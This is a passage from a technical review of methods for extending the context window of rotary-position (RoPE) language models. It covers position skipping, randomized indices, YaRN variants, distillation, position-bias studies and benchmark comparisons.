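Suppose the cut falls after 1,200 tokens and u is 5,000. The first chunk has indices 0 to 1,199. The second has indices 6,200 to 7,047 instead of the usual 1,200 to 2,047. Distances within each chunk are unchanged, while distances between the chunks range from 5,001 to 7,047. Dividing by 4 reduces these to between 1,250.25 and 1,761.75, so the slow pairs turn through angles that occurred in the original training. Nearly half of the query-key comparisons in this text are between tokens in different chunks. No two tokens are between 1,200 and 5,000 apart, but other texts, with different cuts and values of u, cover those distances.

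The training texts do not cover all distances equally often. With a target of 32,768, u has 30,721 possible values, and a distance in the middle of the range occurs with 2,047 of them, or in about one text in 15. The longest distance, 32,767, occurs only when u takes its largest value, and then for only one pair of tokens. Zhu and colleagues trained on 64,000 texts, so we expect about two such pairs in the whole run.

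The table gives perplexities for LLaMA 7B on long US government reports (the GovReport dataset), with position interpolation in every fine-tuned model.

| Training | Length of training texts | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 4.74 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Full-length, target 16,384 | 16,384 | 4.87 | 4.61 | 4.59 | – |
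| Skipping, target 16,384 | 2,048 | 4.84 | 4.60 | 4.60 | – |
| Skipping, target 32,768 | 2,048 | 4.91 | 4.68 | 4.64 | 4.66 |
| Random indices, target 16,384 | 2,048 | 11.63 | 11.54 | 15.16 | – |
| Random indices, target 32,768 | 2,048 | 93.43 | 91.79 | 93.22 | 97.57 |

Fine-tuning with skipped positions on texts of 2,048 tokens performs as well as fine-tuning on texts eight times as long. The extended models also found passkeys in at least 90 percent of trials up to their target lengths. Skipping reduced performance on short texts less than full-length fine-tuning did. On BoolQ, the original model scored 75.1, the model fine-tuned with positions skipped up to 16,384 scored 74.5, and the model fine-tuned at full length scored 71.0.

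The results at extreme lengths are weaker than Zhu and colleagues suggest. They describe an extension to 128,000 tokens with YaRN as successful, and the model no longer collapses, but the extra text makes its predictions worse. Its perplexity on books rises from 9.32 with 32,000 tokens of context to 11.33 with 128,000.

Their comparison also lacks a control model fine-tuned on 2,048 tokens with rescaled indices and no gap, which would show what the gap contributes. This matters because Liu, Yan and colleagues had extended Llama 2 without gaps, by raising its base and fine-tuning on texts of the original length.

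### Why unbroken runs of indices matter

The random-index models in the table received 2,048 indices drawn from the whole target range and sorted. With a target of 32,768, the indices of neighbouring tokens are 16 apart on average, and only about one token in 16 has an index that directly follows the one before it. These models fail on texts of 2,048 tokens as badly as on long ones, so the failure cannot be caused by long distances.

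The likely cause is that the training made the distances between neighbouring tokens irregular. In an ordinary text with indices divided by 16, the previous token is always a sixteenth of a step away. In the random-index training it was one step away on average, but sometimes much less and sometimes several steps. A head that finds the previous token by its rotation cannot work with irregular spacing, and what the model learned instead does not suit the regular spacing of the test. With two chunks, all but one of the 2,047 gaps between neighbours stay regular, so these heads need only the small adjustment that interpolation requires.

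Zhu and colleagues varied the number of chunks because more chunks give more long distances per text but break more runs. On mathematical documents of 16,384 tokens, perplexity was about the same with two chunks (2.60) as with three (2.59), but it was 7.73 with 2,048 chunks, which is equivalent to using random indices.

The spacing between indices also matters. Random indices did much less harm with a target of 16,384, where neighbouring indices are 8 apart on average. *LongRecipe* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used training texts 30 percent as long as the target, which gives an average step of about three. Random indices then worked reasonably well for retrieval, but not for writing code, where exact order matters. Llama 3 8B scored 37.5 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before extension to 80,000 tokens. After extension and further training meant to restore its general abilities,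 it scored 15.4 with random indices and 25.6 with two-chunk skipping.

### From random indices to gaps between sentences

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) introduced random indices in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*. They trained small transformers from scratch on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, with inputs of up to 40 tokens. For each batch they drew indices between 1 and 2,048, sorted them, and assigned them to the tokens in order. They did the same when testing on inputs of 41 to 500 tokens.

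With RoPE, accuracy rose from 31 to nearly 100 percent on sorting and from 52 to 70 percent on string reversal, but stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing on binary multiplication. These figures are the best of 30 training runs. Conditions were easier for the method than in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, because the models were trained from scratch and the same irregular spacing was used in training and testing.

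Later methods kept more of the ordinary numbering. *An Efficient Recipe for Long Context Extension via Middle-Focused Positional Encoding* (Wu, Zhao and Zheng, 2024) introduced CREAM, which divides the indices into parts and samples where the middle part starts and ends. CREAM extended Llama 2 7B from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens without training on texts of that length. *Long Context Alignment with Short Instructions and Synthesized Positions* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SkipAlign for instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests. SkipAlign puts gaps between the indices of a conversation's turns, so that samples of at most 4,096 tokens span up to 100,000 indices.

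LongRecipe, a method from Hu and colleagues, cuts each text into sentences or paragraphs and puts a random gap in the positions before each one, leaving unbroken runs that average 88 tokens. It also favours sentences containing the kinds of token whose predictions change most when a model learns to handle long texts. This choice of text produced most of the gain over two-chunk skipping on a test with several hidden facts. Llama 3 8B, extended to 80,000 tokens, scored 68.8 with two-chunk skipping, 71.9 with the many small gaps and 78.9 with the chosen sentences as well.

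The gains did not carry over to LongBench, a collection of tasks such as question answering and summarising. There LongRecipe scored below both two-chunk skipping and random indices in five of the six combinations of model and target length.

A 2026 self-distillation method, in which a model learns from its own outputs, uses similar gaps between sampled indices. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) sample continuous values instead of whole numbers and report better results at lengths not used in training.

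### Randomized YaRN

In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (June 2026), Mehta, Yin and Durrett returned to fully random indices and combined them with YaRN. For a training text of L tokens, they drew L different whole numbers between 1 and a limit, sorted them, and rotated each token by the YaRN angles for its number. At test time they used ordinary consecutive indices, still with YaRN.

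The limit grows during training, which Mehta and colleagues call a length curriculum. In one setting it rises from 8,000 to 10,000, 12,000 and then 16,000. The indices of an 8,000-token text are almost consecutive at first, and by the end neighbouring indices are two apart on average. This spread is much smaller than the one that ruined LLaMA 7B.

The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 14B, whose original limits are 32,000, 64,000 and 40,000 tokens respectively. They were fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. BABILong scatters the facts of a short story through a long passage from books, and the model must combine three of these facts, for example to work out where a football was before it reached the garden. In MRCR, the model must find one of several similar replies in a long conversation and reproduce it word for word. The training texts for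 both tests had at most about 8,000 tokens. The table gives scores out of 100 at the greatest lengths tested.

| Model | Test | YaRN, ordinary indices | YaRN, two-chunk skipping | Randomized YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | BABILong, 128,000 tokens | 67.2 | 70.2 | 83.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | BABILong, 128,000 tokens | 67.2 | 73.1 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | BABILong, 128,000 tokens | 81.6 | 76.7 | 87.5 |
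| Qwen2.5 7B | MRCR, 64,000–128,000 tokens | 44.1 | 37.5 | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | MRCR, 64,000–128,000 tokens | 11.9 | 9.3 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | MRCR, 64,000–128,000 tokens | 55.1 | 41.2 | 81.9 |

Randomized YaRN is best in every row. The table also has a column for ordinary indices, a control missing from the original experiments on skipping. Averaged over all lengths beyond those in training, two-chunk skipping scored below plain YaRN fine-tuning in five of the six combinations of model and test.

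Mehta and colleagues attribute their gains to sampling, which exposes the model to rotations that occur in longer texts. This cannot be the whole explanation for Qwen2.5. Its sampled indices reached only 16,000, and training used a YaRN factor of 2, so the slowest pairs turned no further than they originally did at a distance of 8,000. The tests used a factor of 4, so at 128,000 tokens the same pairs turn as far as they originally did at 32,000, which is further than they turned during fine-tuning.

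Irregular spacing may instead discourage the model from relying on the exact distances in its few training examples. Qwen2.5 fine-tuned with unchanged positions scored 95 on BABILong within the training lengths and 63 at 128,000 tokens, which suggests that it overfitted the short examples.

That unmodified model also scored 90.2 at 64,000 tokens, the same as Randomized YaRN, so on this test the method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning appears mostly at the greatest length. Some of the evidence is also limited, because the MRCR training set has 60 examples and the longest test group has 31. On LongBench v2, which uses real documents, the method beat plain YaRN fine-tuning by 4.4 points for Olmo 3 and 1.5 for Qwen2.5, or about six and two questions.

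### What simulated distance leaves out

Skipping indices exposes the model to the angles of long distances during fine-tuning, but not to the many extra tokens that dilute attention in a long text. Evidence that gets 92 percent of the attention weight among 2,000 irrelevant tokens would get only about 15 percent among 128,000. Fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens does not train the model to produce the higher scores it will need. Ruoss and colleagues identified this loss of sharpness as a separate cause of failure that their method does not address. YaRN's temperature partly compensates for it, which may be one reason skipping to 128,000 tokens worked better with YaRN than with plain interpolation.

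The gap in the numbering also does not create a real relationship between distant passages. Zhu and colleagues took the two chunks of text from random places in a document, from places as far apart as their indices indicated, or from one continuous passage that the numbering split in two. The continuous version teaches the model that a sentence continues thousands of tokens later, which is false of any real document. Perplexity on government reports at 16,384 tokens was 4.60, 4.60 and 4.68, respectively. The choice should have mattered more if the model were learning how distant parts of a document relate, although perplexity is a crude measure of this.

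Wu, Wang and colleagues compared simulated distance with real length. They fine-tuned one version of Llama 2 7B with SkipAlign and another on unrelated conversations joined end to end to fill 50,000 tokens. A model gains nothing from attending beyond the current conversation, so the useful distances in the joined text stay below 4,096 tokens. SkipAlign averaged 61.6 percent on a needle-in-a-haystack test, compared with 50 for the joined text, but scored lower on summaries, with 26.1 compared with 27.7. Both gaps are modest, but we would expect this pattern if simulated distance helps a model find a single distant fact and does little for tasks that draw on a whole document.

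They conclude that long-range dependencies matter more than length, but one of their own variants counts against a simple reading of this. Putting the gap between a request and its answer stretches the strongest dependency in the data, yet another model, Yi 6B, scored only 42.4 on LongBench with this variant, compared with 43.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 45.3 with gaps between turns.

### Controlling how many tokens matter

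In natural text we cannot tell which earlier tokens a prediction needs. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) therefore built a task in which they could set the number of earlier tokens needed. Each sequence alternates between markers and bits. A few of the markers, k in total, belong to a special set, and the model must say whether the sum of the bits that follow them is odd or even. The other tokens are filler. The researchers can change k and the sequence length independently.

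They trained small RoPE models from scratch with two-chunk skipping on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens, and tested them on up to 500. Models trained with k up to 8 were almost perfect at 500 tokens when the test stayed within those values. Accuracy fell quickly when k was higher than in training, even at the training lengths. Models trained with k up to 10 or 12 handled all those values at the training lengths but lost accuracy on longer sequences, especially when k was large.

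Position skipping therefore let the model apply a learned operation at ten times the training distance, but did not teach it to combine more pieces of information. The result also shows that adding irrelevant tokens need not make the model fail, since the longest sequences held ten times as many tokens as any in training. However, the markers made the relevant tokens easier to recognise than they usually are in real documents.

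In a small test on natural language in the same study, Golowich and colleagues trained one model on texts of 64 tokens, using skipping for the last 30 percent of training, and another on texts of 128 tokens.

| Model | Perplexity at 64 tokens | Perplexity at 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 64 tokens, then with skipping | 17.59 | 14.74 |
| Trained on 128 tokens | 17.62 | 14.49 |

The first model gets about 90% of the benefit that the second gets from the extra 64 tokens. Attending to five well-chosen tokens among those 64 recovered nearly all of that benefit. Next-token prediction seems to need only a few distant tokens at a time, which would explain why skipping does so well on perplexity and retrieval. Summaries need many distant tokens, and chains of reasoning need several in the right order. On a task with chains of variables that copy one another, RoPE with skipping did much worse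 than a method that gives related tokens matching indices.

### Short documents packed into long windows

Packing joins short documents until they fill a long window, with a mask that stops each document from attending to the others. Later documents then have high position indices, but the distances within them remain short. Because RoPE attention depends on positions only through the distances between them, a model should learn nothing more from packed documents than from the same documents one at a time.

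Meta's April 2026 study *Short Data, Long Context* reports long-range retrieval in a model trained on short documents packed into long windows. The researchers first trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in windows of 2,048, after which it scored zero on needle-in-a-haystack and RULER tests at long range. They then trained it on another 10 billion tokens in packed windows of 128,000. Half of the documents had fewer than 470 words, and only one in a hundred had more than about 5,000.

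One group of models learned by ordinary next-token prediction and the other by distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher assigns to every next token. The teacher was Llama 4 Scout, which can handle 10 million tokens. The distilled students retrieved better than the other models with each of three choices of base. The best choice was 10,000 for the short windows and 500,000 for the long ones.

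The researchers acknowledge that distillation was not the only source of the ability, because the students trained without it also acquired some. Raising the base is one likely reason, since Liu, Yan and colleagues obtained long-range extrapolation from the same change. The second stage also included whole documents longer than 2,048 tokens, which supplied some real distances beyond those in the first stage. Neither explains why distillation does better, so the researchers propose that the teacher's probabilities carry information about absolute position, which the student learns.

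### Does the teacher's output reveal absolute position?

To test this, the researchers repeated a block of 2,048 tokens 64 times to fill a window of 131,072 tokens. They recorded the teacher's internal vectors and output probabilities at the last content token of every copy. The vectors drifted apart from layer to layer. The ten most likely next tokens stayed largely the same, but their probabilities and order varied from copy to copy. Since the copies were identical, the researchers attributed the differences to position.

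Adding the same number to all of a text's position indices does not change a RoPE model's output if the copies are isolated from each other and the arithmetic is exact, so something else in the test must have produced the differences.

The mask is the most obvious candidate. The researchers describe a mask between documents for the student's training but do not mention one for this test. Without it, each copy can attend to all the copies before it. A model predicts the next word of a passage differently when it has already seen that passage several times, whatever position encoding it uses. The researchers also compared every copy with the first, the only one with nothing before it.

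The claim still fails for Llama 4 Scout, which uses RoPE in some layers and no rotation in others. When the copies are isolated, the layers without rotation also give the same output at every offset, because they don't use the position index. Without isolation, these layers can match a token to the same token in any earlier copy, however far back, which would make the effect of a missing mask larger.

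Rounding could also produce real differences. Models often compute attention in BFloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B the same texts with all position indices shifted by various amounts. The attention weights changed with the shift in BFloat16 but not in 32-bit arithmetic. The change grew with the length of the text and came mostly from attention to the first token.

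Such errors can affect training. Wang and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B on packed, isolated documents, numbering positions either continuously through the window or restarting in each document. The two schemes are equivalent in theory, but restarting gave better RULER scores. Their remedy, AnchorAttention, keeps the documents isolated but lets them all attend to one shared first token. A token at index 100,000 can then attend across a distance of 100,000, but only to the shared token. AnchorAttention scored higher on RULER than either numbering scheme.

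So a teacher's probabilities could vary slightly with absolute position, but it is hard to see how the student would benefit. The student uses RoPE in every layer and trains on isolated documents, so apart from rounding it gives the same output for a document at any offset. If the target changes with the offset, the best the student can do is learn the average. Distillation has a simpler advantage, because a full set of probabilities gives the student more information per token than a single correct answer. The distilled students also had a lower training loss, and a student that is better at copying within short documents may be better at copying over long distances once a larger base has slowed the rotation.

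The researchers call their evidence correlational and suggest repeating the experiment with a teacher that handles only short texts. Restarting the position indices at the start of each document would be an easier test, because it removes any signal of position in the window and changes nothing else about the distillation.

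## Tests of how adapted models use position

The experiments so far mostly measure whether an adapted model can use distant text at all. A model may do so and still treat position differently from the original, so we need to be clear about what faithful positional behaviour would be. It could mean any of these:

- Preservation: on texts within the trained length, the adapted model performs as well as it did before the extension.
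- Order: where the right answer depends on order, as in "the second value filed under this name", the answer changes when the order does.
- Even placement: moving the same evidence to another part of the text leaves accuracy unchanged.

Position sensitivity is how much a model's accuracy changes when the evidence moves within the text. In the best-known pattern, models use evidence less reliably when it is in the middle of the text than when it is at the start or end.

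A model can in principle track the order of statements and still use evidence equally well wherever it appears. If a document gives an old date for a meeting and later a new one, the model should choose the new one wherever the two statements are. But both abilities depend on how attention heads treat distance. A head that ignored distance would treat all positions alike and could not tell the later statement from the earlier one. A head that favours nearer matches can tell them apart, but its attention weakens as the evidence gets farther away.

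Preserving the original model's behaviour can also conflict with making it equally accurate wherever the answer appears, because the original model may already be less accurate at some positions. In *Make Position Uninformative*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 documents to Vicuna-7B, a chat model with an unextended window of 4,000 tokens. It answered 63 percent of questions correctly when the document with the answer came first, 51 percent when it came fifteenth and 64 percent when it came last.

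### Accuracy that depends on placement

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Shuffle the Context*, looked for position sensitivity in models already adapted to long texts. They extended the context of Llama-3-8B from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and that of Qwen-3-4B from 32,000 to 256,000. To do this, they raised the base and trained on 4 and 8 billion tokens of long texts, following the recipe in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2024).

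The test was a RULER task in which the model must return the value of one key from a text containing many key-value pairs. With standard fine-tuning, accuracy depended strongly on the answer's position. Qwen's accuracy was lower in the middle of the text, giving the familiar U shape. These curves come from a single task, and the question is always at the end, so evidence far from the question is also near the start. The curves therefore cannot show whether accuracy depends on distance from the question or on absolute position.

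### Training for the same prediction under shifted indices

To reduce this dependence, Li and colleagues run each training text through the model twice. In the first pass the tokens have their ordinary indices, and the model learns next-token prediction as usual. For the second pass they pick a random split point and add a random number, at most the length of the text, to every index after it. The text itself does not change. A penalty then pushes the second set of predictions towards the first. For each token after the split it is

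Σ p′(x) · ln(p′(x) / p(x))

where p(x) is the probability of next token x in the ordinary pass, p′(x) is its probability in the shifted pass, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The penalty is zero when the two passes agree. The ordinary predictions serve as a fixed target, so the penalty changes the model only through the shifted pass.

PoSE also puts a gap in the indices, but it trains directly on the next token of the text, while this method trains the model to match its own ungapped prediction. A second, cyclic variant adds a random number to all the indices and wraps those that pass the end back to zero. In a text of eight tokens, the indices could be:

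| Numbering | Indices | Distance from last token to first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | 7 |
| Skip, split after five tokens, gap of 3 | 0 1 2 3 4 8 9 10 | 10 |
| Cyclic, shift of 3 | 3 4 5 6 7 0 1 2 | −1 |

The skip variant lengthens distances across the split but keeps the tokens in order. The cyclic variant changes a distance Δ across the wrap to Δ − L′, where L′ is the length of the text. The new distance is negative, as if the earlier token came later. The causal mask prevents such distances in ordinary use. The sizes are also reversed, so the nearest token across the wrap appears farthest away.

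Li and colleagues expect the skip to disturb mainly the fast pairs and so push the model towards relying on content and coarse position. The arithmetic for Llama supports this. With their base of 8 million, even the largest shift turns the slowest 17 of the 64 pairs by at most about 32 degrees, so those pairs can still match content almost as before.

The table gives scores for Llama-3-8B. Li and colleagues applied YaRN without further training to test the model at two and four times its training length. In the ordinal test, the same key appears several times with different values, and the model must return a particular one, such as the third.

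| Training | RULER, 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens with YaRN | 256,000 tokens with YaRN | Ordinal test, 64,000 | Chained variables, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.25 | 42.03 | 23.90 | 44.0 | 70.4 |
| PoSE | 67.47 | 58.21 | 43.18 | 48.2 | 61.4 |
| Skip variant | 69.29 | 59.43 | 44.74 | 59.4 | 43.9 |
| Cyclic variant | 71.30 | 60.89 | 45.33 | 42.0 | 67.1 |

Both variants score 12 to 14 points higher than standard fine-tuning on the RULER average, but PoSE already gains 10. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on gapped indices, and matching the two predictions adds a little more. An ablation after 200 training steps also suggests this. The baseline scored 47.9, a version that added next-token prediction on the shifted text scored 56.5, and the full method scored 59.2. Adding a second pass with random noise in place of shifted indices gained less than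 two points.

The largest gain was on the task used for the placement curves, where Llama's accuracy rose from 31 percent to 83 percent with the skip variant and 88 percent with the cyclic one. For Qwen, both variants also raised the middle of the curve, but the skip variant raised the RULER average at 256,000 tokens only from 67.0 to 68.1. At 1 million tokens the average rose more, from 45.3 to 50.4.

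The cyclic variant has the best RULER average but the worst score on the ordinal test, below standard fine-tuning. Li and colleagues warn that perturbations of this kind, which place positions more evenly, can conflict with questions about order, and they recommend the skip variant. With the skip variant, however, Llama's score for following a chain of variables that copy one another fell from 70.4 to 43.9. On Qwen at 256,000 tokens, the score on this task fell from 95.4 to 78.6 with the cyclic variant but only to 93.1 with the skip variant. Neither variant is clearly safe for tasks that link several facts.

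Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 64.7 before extension to 61.7 after standard fine-tuning. The skip variant did not prevent the drop, with a score of 61.2.

### Why extended models get worse at short texts

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongReD*, studied this loss by raising the base of Llama 3 8B and training it on 1 billion tokens of long text. They then compared its internal vectors with those of the original model on texts of 8,192 tokens. For an extension to 128,000 tokens, the average cosine similarity was 0.83 after the base change alone and 0.94 after training, so fine-tuning moved the model only partway back towards its original internal behaviour. Across a range of extended models, those that stayed more similar to the original generally kept more of their MMLU score.

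The other cause identified is forgetting. Scores on four short-text tests recovered within about the first 32 training steps and then slowly fell. The rotation was the same throughout, so it cannot by itself explain the later decline. Replacing half of the long texts with texts of 8,000 tokens raised all four scores, but the score on programming problems rose only from 14.0 to 16.5, still below the original model's 34.8.

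The proposed remedy, LongReD, combines training on long texts with two kinds of distillation from the original model. On short texts, the extended model learns to reproduce the original's internal vectors in a few selected layers. On texts of the original window length with gaps in their position indices, it learns to match the final-layer vectors that the original produces with ordinary indices. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, with the short-text score averaged over 17 tests.

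| Version | Short-text average | Programming | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2 | 41.2 | – |
| Extended to 32,000, long texts only | 51.0 | 29.3 | 82.8 |
| Extended to 32,000, LongReD | 54.9 | 39.9 | 85.0 |
| Extended to 128,000, long texts only | 50.1 | 30.0 | 69.7 |
| Extended to 128,000, LongReD | 54.0 | 40.0 | 64.9 |

At 32,000 tokens, LongReD keeps 99.4 percent of the original short-text average, against 92.5 percent for plain long-text training. Most of the improvement is in programming, where exact order matters. This fits the earlier losses on BoolQ under interpolation. At 128,000 tokens, LongReD scores nearly five points lower than plain training on RULER, or about one point lower with a different way of sampling the gaps. Mistral 7B is harder to restore. When extended to 128,000 tokens, it keeps 80 percent of its short-text average after plain training and at most 93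 percent with LongReD.

The extended model can also copy the original too closely. When Dong and colleagues distilled on texts of 8,192 tokens instead of 1,024, the RULER score at the 32,000 setting fell from 85.0 to 75.5. The model's positional vectors, which represent each place in the text, had a visible break at the old trained length, and the model behaved like the original only up to that length.

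These results concern light training. Dong and colleagues note that developers who trained on more than 100 billion tokens found some short-text abilities largely unaffected or even improved. The tests by Dong's team also measure only whether abilities are preserved, so a restored average score does not show whether the model handles order or placement as it did before.

### Extension methods under one recipe

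Most comparisons of extension methods use different base models and training data. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by extending Llama 2 7B from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens with each method on the same 1 billion tokens of data. The table gives perplexity on books and scores out of 100 on the other tests.

| Method | Perplexity, 32,000 tokens | Needle | LongBench | RULER, 32,000 | RULER, 64,000 |
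|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 5.95 | 42.1 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 0.0 |
| YaRN | 5.93 | 46.7 | 33.5 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| Dynamic base change | 5.79 | 83.7 | 35.3 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Base change, no fine-tuning | 14.52 | 18.8 | 25.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that perplexity is a good general indicator even for long texts. It separates the model that was not fine-tuned from the others. But among the fine-tuned models, interpolation and YaRN have nearly the same perplexity and the same LongBench score, yet differ by 21 points on RULER. The base model scored 32.9 on LongBench when given only 4,000 tokens of each task, so that benchmark hardly reflects the extension.

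The ranking of methods also calls for caution because Lu and colleagues searched for good scale factors for the base change but kept the original ones for interpolation and YaRN. We would also expect a fixed factor to cause the collapse at 64,000 tokens, and the dynamic base change does not use one. Every method lowered performance on short tasks. On a code-completion task with inputs of about 1,000 tokens, the original model scored 68.2 and the three fine-tuned models scored between 54 and 57.

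*Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) held the extension method fixed and varied the model. The team trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, then raised the rotary base and trained each model on 10 billion tokens of longer texts. Scores on RULER, a long-text benchmark, ranged from 44.7 to 67.7 at 32,000 tokens. Four design choices reduced long-text ability: normalising queries and keys, sharing keys and values between heads, limiting some layers to a sliding window, and pre-training on texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192. The number of these choices in a model explained 67 percent of the variation in scores on a second long-text benchmark.

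More training did not remove the differences. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens of extension training than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. All the models used the same kind of rotation, changed in the same way, so a recipe that works on Llama may work less well on other models for reasons unrelated to RoPE. This limits how far we can generalise from the many extension studies that use only Llama models.

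### What each kind of test can detect

Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so it can hide a serious error almost completely. If a model answers a question wrongly at the end of 10,000 tokens and gives the correct token a probability of one in a thousand, that token's loss is 6.9, which adds only 0.0007 to the average. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) makes this argument theoretically, with a model that makes confident mistakes while its average loss comes arbitrarily close to zero. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) shows the practical consequence, reporting that Llama 2, with its window of 4,096 tokens, has perplexity comparable to that of models built for long texts.

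Bertsch and colleagues found the same weakness during training. The loss at the end of the extension explained 6 percent of the variation in long-text scores. Scores on tests run before the extension explained more, but even those on the 8,000-token version of the same benchmark explained only 32 percent.

Retrieval tests stop being informative once a model can reliably retrieve a distant fact. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the context window of Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens by training it on 200 billion tokens. Its score on the needle retrieval test was close to the maximum after 20 billion, but perplexity computed over the answer tokens alone kept improving until about 150 billion.

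The dip also appeared in answer perplexity. In texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, perplexity was highest when the fact lay 30 to 80 percent of the way in, and the dip shrank with more training. Across checkpoints, answer perplexity correlated somewhat more strongly than the needle score with later scores on three long-text benchmarks (an average of 0.82 against 0.75, ignoring sign). All the checkpoints come from one training run in which almost everything improved together, so the difference is suggestive at best.

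Placement tests detect differences between positions that an average hides, but a method can flatten the accuracy curve by making the ends as bad as the middle. Ma and colleagues therefore report accuracy at the worst position alongside the mean, since lowering the ends improves neither. Even a high, flat curve does not show that a model tracks order, because the model could find any single fact and still confuse the first value with the third. Of the tests here, only the ordinal one checks this, and we have its results for one model at one length.

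Gao and colleagues prefer to test models on a broad set of practical tasks after instruction tuning. This avoids penalising a base model for failing to follow instructions, but an average over many tasks cannot show which use of position has failed.

### Whether RoPE causes the dip

A dip in recall for the middle of a text after extension does not show that the rotation caused it. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to begin with the first items, while those trained to recall only the last few favoured the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together had a U-shaped recall curve. Because GPT-2 uses learned position vectors, the dip can occur without RoPE. Llama 3.2 1B, which uses RoPE, recalled almost everything, though it tended to start from either end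 of the list.

Disrupting the attention sinks removed the preference for the start of the list and worsened recall of the whole list, but had no effect on recall of the last items. Strong attention to the first tokens therefore seems to produce the side of the U at the start of the list. Reducing that attention might be a poor fix, because Bertsch and colleagues found that models with stronger sinks did better on long texts.

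The causal mask gives early tokens a further advantage. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that, in transformers made only of attention layers, the layers' combined attention concentrates on the first token as depth increases. Position bias also depends on the training data. In a controlled task in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, the dip in the middle appeared only when the training data favoured both the beginning and the end. The dip also varies with the task. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports that models given lists of up to ten instructions did not generally follow the middle ones less often.

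The most direct evidence about training data comes from Ma and colleagues, who explain how fine-tuning can teach a preference for certain places. Suppose a model must decide which of several documents holds the answer. The probability it should give to the document x in slot j is proportional to

π(j) · F₁(x) / F₀ⱼ(x)

where π(j) is how often the answer stands in slot j, F₁(x) is how likely such a document is as the answer document, and F₀ⱼ(x) is how likely it is as an irrelevant document in that slot. Search engines rank the most convincing documents first. If the training examples keep this order, misleading documents fill the early slots and F₀ⱼ is large there. A convincing document might then be 20 times as likely to be the answer as a distractor in the last slot, but only five times in the first. The model learns to trust the last slot four times as much, even if the answer is equally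 common in every slot.

Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on the same questions and correct answers with the documents either in search order or shuffled. After training in search order, the model's accuracy was 53 percent with the answer first, 65 percent with it in the middle and 68 percent with it at the end. After training on shuffled documents, accuracy was 62, 65 and 65 percent. Both models used the same rotation, so the order of the training documents alone caused the lower accuracy on early answers in the model trained in search order.

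In one case, uneven accuracy across positions did trace back to RoPE. Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on shuffled documents to reproduce the answer it gives when it sees only the right document. The dip disappeared, but accuracy rose from 58 percent with the right document at the start to 74 percent with it at the end. This rise disappeared with only 10 documents, or in a version of the model with a window of 16,000 tokens. Shrinking the index step between neighbouring tokens also flattened the rise but made exact copying less accurate, as we would expect from the effect of interpolation on fast pairs. They then retrained the model with ordinary steps inside each document and smaller gaps between documents. This preserved exact copying and halved the spread of accuracy across positions without changing the mean.

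## Experiments that remove or replace the rotation

Several teams have tested whether a model still needs rotation once it has learned to use position. Some train models without rotation, some remove it after training, and others remove it from only some dimension pairs or layers. Fine-tuning with rescaled or skipped positions cannot answer this question because it leaves the rotation in place.

### Why models without rotation learn slowly

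NoPE models, which get token order only from the causal mask, learn less well than rotary models. Barbero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B models from scratch on texts of 8,192 tokens, and perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 4.86 without rotation and 4.46 with it. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) found a proportionally similar gap. They trained models with 494 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, and perplexity was 23.77 for the NoPE model and 21.72 for the rotary model.

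Gelberg's team, most of it at the company Sakana AI, looks for the cause at the start of training. They measure how strongly a head favours certain places with a quantity called positional bias:

bias = (1/T) Σ_i Σ_{j≤i} c_ij α_ij

Here T is the number of tokens, α_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j, and the c_ij are fixed numbers that add up to zero for each i. To measure attention to the current token, c is 1 for the token itself and −1/(i − 1) for each earlier one. For the third token, c is therefore 1 for itself and −½ for each of the two earlier tokens. The sum is zero if its attention is spread evenly, and 0.7 if its weight is 0.8 on itself and 0.1 on each earlier token. The gradient of the bias measures how strongly the bias responds to small changes in the query and key matrices, and so how fast training can create the pattern.

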